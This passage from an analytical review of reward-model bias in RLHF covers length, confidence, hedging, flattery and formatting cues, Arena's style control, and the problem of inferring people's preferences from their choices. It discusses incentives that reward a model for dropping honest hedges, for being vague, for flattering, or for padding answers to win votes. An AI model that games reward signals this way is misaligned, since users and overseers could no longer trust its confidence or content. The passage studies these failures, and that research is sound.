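Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". These names are too strong, because they sorted the pairs by which answer the annotator chose and not by what the question required. A careless choice of a padded answer would count as length-sensitive. Any model that gives up a preference for length will also do worse on the pairs where the longer answer won, almost automatically. Overall accuracy is more informative. Uniform suppression lowered it by three to four points, so length had been helping the ordinary model predict what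 people chose. That is a real loss if people's choices are the standard, but by another standard, some of those lost points might be mistakes that the model no longer copies.

The adaptive model does not consistently beat the ordinary one. It was also ahead on a set of general conversations, but it fell behind on technical questions from Stack Exchange and when Bu and colleagues rebuilt it on two other language models. It beat both methods of uniform suppression in all of these tests. The loss from suppression ranged from less than half a point on the conversations to more than six points on the technical questions.

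*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller loss of accuracy with a different correction. In its test data, annotators had chosen the longer answer in 58 per cent of pairs and the shorter in 40 per cent, and the answers in the remaining pairs were equally long. An ordinary reward model was right on 80 per cent of the pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and 59 per cent of those where they chose the shorter. The correction changed these figures to 71 and 67 per cent and lowered accuracy over all pairs from 70.8 to 69.0 per cent.

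Zhao and colleagues treat near-equal accuracy on the two groups as a sign of success, which it would be if length had no validity as a cue. But if it rains on 58 per cent of days, a forecaster should lean towards rain when the other signs are unclear, and she will then be right more often on wet days than on dry ones. Both a judge who uses a valid cue properly and one who overuses it can be expected to have uneven error rates, so the unevenness alone does little to distinguish them.

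### Length when the content is known

A stricter test is whether the cue still affects a judge's preference once the judge knows the content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, diagnose length bias only when a longer answer wins despite worse content. To apply this rule at scale, they have a language model rewrite answers at different lengths without changing their meaning, for instance by adding or removing filler. They flag a pair if more than half of the rewrites reverse the reward model's preference.

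Their next step is more debatable. Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length. They add the shortened A and B to the training data, with B as the winner. This label comes from the reward model's own preference at equal length, and no person has compared the two texts. If the annotators had liked A's fuller explanations for their own sake, the new label would count against something the annotators wanted.

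School mathematics avoids this difficulty because it has answer keys. Fein and colleagues, who found that several newer reward models penalise wordiness, used problems that a small language model had attempted 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one wrong and one correct solution, averaging 184 and 171 words, and had the same model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model passes the test if it prefers the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one has been expanded.

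Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference between equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone never lets a wrong answer win. Correctness should then screen off length, meaning that once the model can tell which solution is correct, length should have no further influence on its choice. They state that their aim is "not global length neutrality", so scores can still rise with length across a varied set of answers, where longer ones may contain more useful content.

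Their correction removed a direction in each model's internal representation that separates wordy from concise correct solutions. On RewardBench 2, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old model that favoured wordiness. In one of the models that penalised wordiness, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. If the target were zero correlation, this second result would count as a failure, even though the correction made the model less likely to reject correct answers for being long.

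A maths solution is still a special case, because correctness is nearly all that most people want from it.

### What people do with an adviser's confidence

Psychologists have studied confidence as a cue for longer than AI researchers have. According to the confidence heuristic, people simply take confident advisers to be more knowledgeable. On another account, people assume that confidence goes with accuracy until they learn otherwise. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue for the second account. In their experiments, participants chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choices depended on calibration, the match between how confident a witness was and how often she was right, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.

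*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) shows how people revise their trust in a confident witness. In one of its experiments, as The Psychologist describes it, people at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible, so an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was sure of it.

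Checking whether someone's confidence matches their accuracy takes some mental effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Adults later trusted the second witness. Children of five and six trusted the first, and so did adults who had to do another task at the same time.

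Annotators usually choose between two answers without learning which claims were true, so they seldom have the information they would need to revise their judgments. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied how people judge advisers with and without that information. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser. Confident advisers were on average 95 per cent sure of their estimates, and unconfident ones 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, half of each kind gave correct advice and half gave wrong advice, and participants saw the true weight every time. Confident advisers who were wrong got low credibility ratings.

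In the second study, where information about accuracy was missing or had to be bought, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. Participants also became less interested in buying an adviser's record as the adviser's confidence went up. This is worse than ordinary overuse, because confidence discouraged participants from getting the record that would have shown them how far to trust it. Similarly, an annotator who could look up whether sore throats are always viral may decide after reading a firm answer that they don't need to.

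Sah and colleagues are cautious about applying this result to everyday life. In many earlier studies, advisers were free to express the confidence they felt, which was often correlated with accuracy, so people who followed it may have been acting rationally. Sah and colleagues deliberately broke that link by assigning confidence at random.

People still make errors when given the missing information. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 participants estimate the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers, who differed in accuracy, average confidence and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. Participants adjusted to each adviser, but they were considerably less accurate than a model that combined all the available information optimally, partly because they gave their own judgement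 too much weight. These errors persisted in a second experiment, where participants read descriptions of each adviser's strengths and their own. Telling annotators how well calibrated a language model is would probably help them use its tone better, but not optimally.

### How reward models score a hedge

Fein and colleagues measured what five reward models do with expressions of doubt. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions, and they set out how an ideal reward model would rank the four possible cases:

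right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, which is the reverse of the correct order. Hedging a correct answer also made them pick it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 per cent on average. The researchers had added the hedges themselves, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. A model that had learned from naturally hedged answers could reasonably rely on hedges to some extent, but only for questions it cannot answer. Before any correction, the models preferred directness whether or not they had ranked the plain answers correctly.

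The ideal ranking may look odd, since it gives the top score to a lucky guess delivered with full confidence. It can still encourage honesty, depending on the sizes of the steps. Let a language model be right with probability p. By dropping the hedge it gains the first step if it is right, and loses the last step if it is wrong. Directness pays only if

p × (right and direct − right and hedged) > (1 − p) × (wrong and hedged − wrong and direct).

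If the last step is three times as large as the first, a language model should be direct only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. With the ranking that the five reward models showed, that threshold is negative, so being direct increases the expected reward however unsure the language model is. Training then gives it no incentive to distinguish answers it is 80 per cent sure of from answers it is 60 per cent sure of.

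In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and noted which label each reward model scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the model could pick the correct answer to the same question. A perfect correlation would be 1. The best model reached 0.35 and the worst 0.00.

They again removed the internal directions associated with the cue, this time at several strengths, and measured overcorrection at the higher ones. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at the standard strength but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. For another, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but fell to 0.10 at the standard strength. These directions probably encoded both a general preference for high confidence and some real information about what the model knew, so a light correction removed more of the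 preference than of the information, while a heavy one removed both.

### Whether a calibrated tone is part of quality

A judge who has checked an answer learns nothing more from its tone about whether it is correct. She still has reason to consider the tone, because the user who receives the answer has usually not checked it and can use the tone to decide what to check.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 50 confident answers and 20 of the 50 hedged answers are wrong. Suppose a user has time to look up half of the 100 answers. If she looks up the hedged ones, she catches 20 of the 30 errors. If all the answers sounded alike, she would catch 15 on average. With a better-calibrated model, whose confident answers included only 2 of the 30 errors, she would catch 28 by looking up the hedged ones. There are 70 correct answers in all three cases, but the answers are not equally useful. So although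 correctness screens off tone when the target is correctness, it doesn't when the target is usefulness to someone deciding how far to trust the answer.

An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this, as long as the hedges are in the right places. When the researchers hedged only the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, and their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. In another condition, hedges followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, and 69 per cent of them were on real errors. Compared with no hedges, acceptance of the errors it flagged was only 16 points lower, and acceptance of the correct turns it flagged by mistake was 49 per cent instead of 87. None of the differences in this second condition was statistically significant, and the numbers of turns were small. Still,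 the pattern is what one would expect, since people treat a hedge as a reason for doubt and a misplaced one can lead them to reject a correct answer.

Hedging can also become a shortcut. A judge who punishes false statements but lets vague ones pass will teach a language model to be vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by counting words such as "possibly", "seems" and "might". Longer descriptions are allowed more hedges, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges reduce it to 61 per cent of its original value. The rule is easy to apply, but it penalises an accurate "possibly" about a blurred photograph as much as an evasive one about a sharp photograph.

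Calibration is also hard to reward because it is a property of a set of answers, and an annotator who compares two answers to one question can't tell from a single "I'm fairly sure" whether the speaker is well calibrated. In the sore-throat example she has a little more evidence, because the symptoms themselves call for "probably". A doctor could mark the firm version as an error without knowing the language model's track record. But when a remark such as "I'm not entirely sure" comes before a date or a sum, its accuracy depends on what the language model knew, and neither the annotator nor the doctor can tell that from the text.

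## People's own choices as the standard

The least demanding reference standard is what people choose. By this standard, a reward model is biased if it gives a cue more or less weight than people do, regardless of their reasons. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers would pick an answer formatted as a list over the same answer in prose. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the list format is then worth about 0.41 points. A reward model is therefore biased if it adds two points for the list format, and also if it adds none.

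Reward models learn from people's choices, but they can still fail by this standard. If lists usually came with good advice in the training data, for example, the model may credit the list for the advice. Checking for this requires varying only the cue, here the list, and measuring how both the model's scores and people's choices change.

### Making a matched pair

It isn't enough to compare the average score of answers that have the cue with the average score of answers that lack it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why with an example about tone. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that responds only to typos will seem to dislike negativity. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

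average of [R(question, answer with the cue) − R(question, same answer without the cue)],

where R is the reward model's score. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so a language model has to write the other. Even when the instruction is to change nothing else, it usually does change something. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typos along the way. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice:

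1. Take an answer without the cue and have a language model add the cue.
2. Have the language model remove the cue from this new version.
3. Score the two rewritten versions and subtract. The original answer plays no part in the comparison.

Suppose a prose answer with several typos scores 2.0. GPT-4o rewrites it as a list and corrects the typos, and the list scores 2.9. GPT-4o then turns the list back into prose, still without typos, and this version scores 2.6. With a single rewrite, the list format would seem to add 0.9 points, but 0.6 of that came from correcting the typos. The double rewrite compares the list with the corrected prose, so it measures the effect of the format as 0.3 points.

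The errors cancel on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the cue is present. The method would fail if the language model added advice whenever it made a list and cut advice whenever it went back to prose. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average when both conditions hold, but they offer the proof only as evidence that the method can work.

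The wording of the instruction also matters, because it defines the cue. "Make this longer" may produce either padding or more advice.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare reward models with people. They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the cue higher;

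miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of human voters prefer different versions.

People have a skew too, namely the share of pairs in which their majority prefers the version with the cue. An ideal reward model, according to the paper, has a skew close to people's and a miscalibration of zero. (This is unrelated to the calibration of a speaker's confidence.)

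A reward model can match people on skew and still disagree with them about individual pairs. If people prefer the technical version in 20 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in a different 20, both skews are 20 per cent, but miscalibration is 40 per cent.

The study used 100 questions for each of five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Arena users. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language technology. GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites.

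Three people voted on each pair. For four of the cues, the voters were crowd workers in the United States and Britain, about 300 per cue, who could also declare a tie and had to give a reason. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the researchers voted on those. The vagueness result is therefore partly a comparison with the opinions of experts who had a hypothesis about the outcome.

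The other side of the comparison consisted of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and three general language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

### Where reward models and people differed

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, averaged over the five cues. Miscalibration was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness but about 15 per cent for lists. The table shows the skews, excluding pairs where the human vote was tied or fully split. The last column follows from the agreement rates in the paper's appendix.

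| Cue | People preferred the version with the cue | Reward models preferred it | Pairs with a unanimous human vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | 40 of 95 |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 29 of 91 |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less often than people | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% | 56 of 98 |

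The reward models favored lists nearly as strongly as the study could measure, but people chose lists just as often. By the standard of people's choices, the study gives no reason to call the models' preference a bias, even though lists are a common example of a superficial cue. The clear failures are length and jargon, where people had a preference and the models had either the opposite preference or none.

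The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people were evenly divided.

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the matched pairs, people preferred the jargon version only 20.9 per cent of the time. It is plausible that jargon in the training data often came with better content, and that people dislike it when the content is the same. The reward models seem to have learned from this association to favour jargon itself, which people would not endorse. For lists, the training figure was 65.5 per cent, and people's preference was stronger in the matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest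 that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable to the crowd workers. They also told the workers to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have contributed.

Some of the pairs are also less well matched than the method requires. In one pair excerpted from the vagueness experiment, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose, so a model that favors structure might choose the vague answer for that reason alone. The sample lengthened answer about exercise is more detailed as well as longer, adding specifics such as 30 minutes a day of jogging or cycling. The appendix also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This may be a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the "plain" versions in the list experiment could have kept some of their structure.

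Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and retrained the models with the same winner as before. Miscalibration fell by about 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, and the models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection. In every new pair, the answer with the cue loses, so the training pushes the model away from the cue whether or not people like it. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness clearly exceed sampling error.

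### How much three votes can show

Each pair received only three votes, which is few when people disagree. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 100 per cent and a two-to-one vote as 67 per cent. If every voter tossed a coin, a quarter of the votes would be unanimous and the rate would average 75 per cent, or slightly less if some voters declared ties. The actual rates were 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for flattery, so for these two cues the majority on a pair is little help in predicting what a fourth voter would choose. Agreement was higher on lists (80.7 per cent) and highest on vagueness (85.7 per cent), where the voters were colleagues.

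The totals are more reliable than the individual verdicts. With about 90 pairs, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points, but the gaps for length and jargon are 26 and 27 points. Careless voting can't easily explain these gaps, because random votes pull a result towards 50 per cent and would have made people look less averse to length and jargon than they are. Counting every tied or split pair as a win for the cue would raise people's figures only to 41 per cent for length and 28 per cent for jargon.

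The noise affects miscalibration more, and miscalibration has to be compared with a baseline. If a reward model chose the list in 89.5 per cent of pairs but picked those pairs at random, it would disagree with people on only about 19 per cent, because both nearly always choose the list. The observed 13 to 15 per cent is only a little better. For jargon, random picking at the observed rates would give about 48 per cent, so a figure above 50 means that the reward models did no better than chance at predicting which uses of jargon people would accept. The contrast between 15 and 50 per cent therefore exaggerates how much better the models predict people's choices about lists than about jargon.

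A deeper problem is that skew measures only which version scored higher, not by how much. Suppose that in every pair, 60 per cent of all readers would prefer the list. A perfect reward model would score the list 0.41 higher in every pair, so its skew would be 100 per cent. But a majority of three randomly drawn readers would favour the list in only about 65 per cent of pairs. The perfect model would therefore appear to have an excess skew of 35 points and a miscalibration of 35 per cent.

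A model could also make the opposite mistake, matching people's 90 per cent on lists while giving each list a lead of five points, which corresponds to near-unanimity. If about 80 per cent of individual votes favour the list, a majority of three voters will favour it in about 90 per cent of pairs, and the right lead for 80 per cent is 1.4 points. The size of the lead matters in training because the language model is rewarded with the score itself, so five points for a list would outweigh a good deal of content. A better test of this standard would use the sigmoid function to turn each lead into a predicted share of votes and compare that with the actual share, ideally from many more than three voters.

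### Arena's style control

Arena offers another way to estimate how much weight people give to a cue. Its visitors vote on ordinary answers that nobody has rewritten, so a statistical model has to do the separating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, which the site calls style control. Arena normally ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry strength to each one. Style control adds four terms to the formula:

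P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The z's describe how the two answers differ in length and in how many headers, bold passages and lists they have. Each z is the difference divided by the sum, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales each z to a common spread, which makes the coefficients γ comparable. It estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from the same votes.

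The coefficient for length was 0.249. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation of this measure would win about 56 per cent of the time. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) each correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. When length was left out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

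When LMSYS controlled for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th. The rankings also depended on which features LMSYS counted as style. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length and fell to 13th when it controlled only for formatting. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding what to treat as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

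The coefficients describe associations and lack the causal meaning that a good matched pair would give them. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it longer and also more likely to be right. The regression doesn't include correctness as a variable, so it will credit some of the benefit to length and may deduct it from the score of a chatbot that reasons carefully. The same happens to a chatbot that gives fuller advice if longer answers tend to cover more.

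In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

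Before any adjustment, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, and beat mildly negative ones 65 per cent of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users asked for harsh replies, with requests such as "Roast me". The coefficient for a very negative tone is close to zero (−0.003) because it averages over people who wanted an insult and people who did not. A reward model that gave this tone the same small average weight could still get both kinds of request wrong.

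### If style were equal

Style control estimates which chatbot would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting. A company that strips all formatting before displaying answers should prefer the adjusted ranking, and so should a developer who can easily change a chatbot's layout but not its knowledge. Someone who will read the answers as written has more use for the unadjusted ranking.

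Neither ranking implies that style shouldn't count. In one article, LMSYS says that style and content both matter for human preference, but also that the adjusted score is closer to a model's "intrinsic ability". The second claim depends on a view about what counts as ability, which the votes don't provide.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons halfway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured chatbots from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena called both effects biases and added a term for each to the regression. These terms work mathematically like the one for length. Few people would object to removing the left-hand advantage, because an answer is no better for being on the left. The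 case for removing the company effect is less clear, because a reply that fits the earlier conversation may really be more useful. With lists and length, much of the disagreement is about whether the feature makes an answer better.

Meta tuned an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena's voters and released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena's complaint was about disclosure. By the standard of people's own choices, a model that people choose more often is doing better.

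### Votes from 2026

Style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RSI Arena*. They applied it to chatbots that AI agents had trained. Ten agents each started from the same NVIDIA base model and had six days to turn it into an assistant. Conference visitors and people online then compared the chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own assistant built on that base model. In a second round, each agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three more days to improve it.

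In the first round, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. Its share was 57 per cent when the two answers were similar in length and 81 per cent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. But length had a fairly modest weight in the regression, where formatting and the strength of the chatbots that wrote long answers accounted for much of this success.

| Cue | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
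| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena figures come from 795 and 1,096 votes and have wide margins of error. The first-round weight for length could be anything from about zero to 0.37, so the apparent rise in the second round may be chance. The difference in lists is less likely to be chance, because in both rounds the whole margin of error lies above Arena's earlier values. The voters and the chatbots both differed from Arena's, and either could be the cause. A reward model that gave lists the same weight as Arena voters did in 2024 would have given lists too little weight for RSI Arena's visitors. The standard therefore depends on whose choices count and on which answers.

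Among the chatbots, the adjustment changed which one came first. In the second round, NVIDIA Instruct had a rating of 1,134 without style control, against 1,041 for the chatbot trained by the agent GPT-6 Astra. With style control, the two were about level, at 1,054 and 1,061. Huang and colleagues also ran extra comparisons among the leading chatbots, in which NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 against the Astra-trained chatbot and lost 18. People clearly preferred NVIDIA Instruct's answers as written, which is compatible with the estimate that they would have had no preference if the styles had been equal.

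One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its instructions and training answers to produce longer replies. Another chose its prompts and checkpoints using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted the votes about as well as length alone did.

The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained improved the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens (pieces of words) to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. The old answers had probably left out things people needed, because an accurate style control should have removed most of the gain if the extra length were only padding that voters liked. But the control's four simple terms may not fully adjust for an eightfold increase in length. Longer answers weren't the only way to do well, since the Astra-trained chatbot cut its median from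 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place.

### When people chose the plainer answer

*BiasReducer* builds a test set called Arena-StyleConflict from Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer. It has 1,000 pairs of answers to single questions in English that don't involve code. Five reward models agreed with people on an average of 32.8 per cent of these pairs, ranging from 20.3 to 50.7 per cent. After *BiasReducer* edited the part of each model that turns its internal representation into a score, the average rose to 50.8 per cent.

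Scores below 50 per cent on this stress test don't show whether the models give style the same weight as people do. The test includes only comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer. A model that always preferred the shorter answer would therefore score 100 per cent, even though it would disagree badly with people on other comparisons.

Suppose that in 100 ordinary pairs people choose the longer answer 65 times. A reward model agrees with them on 58 of those pairs and on 13 of the other 35. Its total of 71 is better than the 65 it would get by always choosing the longer answer. But on the 35 pairs where people chose the shorter answer, which are the ones that would qualify for a test like Arena-StyleConflict, it scores only 37 per cent. To tell whether the model relies too much on length, one would have to check whether giving length less weight raised its total above 71.

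For each cue, *BiasReducer* instead picks the correction strength that changes the scores most, as long as accuracy on a separate set of human choices doesn't fall by more than a fixed amount. The procedure can therefore give up some agreement with people to reduce reliance on style. This may be a good trade, but it needs a justification other than people's choices.

### Leanings that the standard accepts

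Matched pairs and style control can show that a reward model exaggerates a preference people have, as with jargon, or favors something people mildly dislike, as with length. They provide no grounds for objecting to people's preferences themselves. When people and reward models both preferred the list in nine pairs out of ten, the models' preference did not count as a shortcut by this standard, whether people found lists easier to use or just took them for a sign of careful work.

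The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, and retraining lowered that share by about eight points. If people's choices are the standard, the models already chose flattery too rarely, and retraining made them worse. Most developers would probably still welcome the change, perhaps because they expect people who think about it to reject their own taste for flattery.

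## Why choices alone cannot separate a taste from a mistake

Someone who enjoys flattery and someone misled by it may choose the same answer every time, and a reward model normally learns only from these choices. Developers who want less flattery usually suspect that people choose it by mistake, but the choices alone can't confirm this.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that collecting more choices would not help separate a taste from a mistake. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what a person wants from what she does. Training a reward model is the same kind of task, where the behaviour is a person's choices between answers.

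### One set of choices, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of behaviour have two parts. A reward function R gives the value a person places on each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into actions, and it contains all her biases, false beliefs and slips. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if

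p(R) = π.

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line: let the planner produce the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. More data can't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

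If an annotator picks the confident answer 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a lead of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points. Here are four explanations of her choices, each of which also allows for random slips.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a confident tone deserves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A confident tone, worth 0.85 points to her | She picks what she likes better | 0.85 points |
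| A correct answer, worth 4.24 points | She can't check, and rightly believes that confident answers are correct 80% of the time and hedged ones 60% | Whatever it adds to the reward model's own check |
| A correct answer, worth 4.24 points | She has the same belief, but both kinds are correct 70% of the time | Nothing |
| A hedged tone, worth 0.85 points to her | She consistently picks against her own preference | Minus 0.85 points |

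If she wants a correct answer, the confident one seems better to her by 0.2 × 4.24 points, which is again 0.85. All four explanations predict the same 70 per cent.

Her choices don't rule out the absurd explanation that she consistently picks against her own preference. People reject it because they already know something about how other people choose. It is easier to settle whether her trust in confident answers is justified, since an answer key would show how often such answers are right. But the key matters only if she wants correct answers, and it can't show that she does.

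Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been playing as if he has them. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show which goal she had, provided the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. An annotator's written reasons are the nearest equivalent to that code.

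### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Preferring the simplest explanation of an annotator's choices does not rule out some very silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits her behaviour can be run to produce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanation that she wants nothing and simply acts as she does comes close to that minimum, because it adds only a few lines to a program for her behaviour. So does the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.

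A sensible explanation of a person's choices also has an opposite of nearly the same length. If all her preferences were reversed, and she pursued the reversed goals backwards, she would behave the same way. We therefore can't determine whether she likes or dislikes confidence by choosing the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, because an explanation that includes a person's biases has to specify how strong each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but little depends on it, because the reversed explanation is enough to stop simplicity from picking the right one. A more serious qualification is that program length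 depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation was right.

A standard reward model comes close to assuming that a rater wants exactly what she chooses. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows only for random error and so treats a consistent preference for confidence as a taste. Training can arrive at a definite set of scores because the formula builds in this assumption.

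### Assumptions that would break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a normative assumption. It concerns what people value, or what counts as a reasonable way to choose, and observation alone can't supply it. Several such assumptions would settle the annotator's case. If we assume that people err only at random, then she likes confidence. If we assume instead that nobody values a confident tone for its own sake, she must want something else from it. If that is accuracy, an answer key can show whether she is right to rely on tone.

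A developer might instead assume that people's choices come closer to what they want when they have more information. The developer could then tell the annotator which answers are correct and let her choose again. If both answers are correct and she still picks the confident one 70 per cent of the time, she has a taste for the confident tone. If she now picks it only 50 per cent of the time, she had been using tone as a sign of accuracy.

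The result of that experiment still needs interpreting. Someone could object that the annotator ignored the information, or that receiving it changed what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about Alice. In practice, they note, one would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her behaviour this way already involves many normative assumptions. Economists' criteria for a mistaken choice are also normative assumptions.

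Some of these assumptions are so weak that hardly anyone would dispute them, such as that an answer is no better for being on the left of the screen. People also often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share many assumptions. But they also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of decision theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. An annotator's view of her own mistakes may be just as easy to change.

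The theorem does not rule out telling tastes from mistakes. But a developer who does so relies partly on something other than the choices, and others can ask her what it is.

### Cues that never come apart

Even if annotators make no mistakes at all, their choices may not reveal which feature they liked. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which the choices do reveal it. One is overlap, which requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of appearing:

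0 < P(features of the question, of answer A and of answer B) < 1.

Answers that are both complete and short are rare, for example, because a complete answer usually needs some elaboration.

Suppose a dataset contains only long complete answers and short incomplete ones, and annotators choose the long complete answer 70 per cent of the time. If completeness is worth c points and length is worth l, the choices show that c + l = 0.85. Completeness could be worth 0.85 points and length nothing, or completeness could be worth 2 points and length could subtract 1.15 because people dislike it. A million more comparisons of the same kind would measure the sum very precisely but would not show how to divide it between completeness and length.

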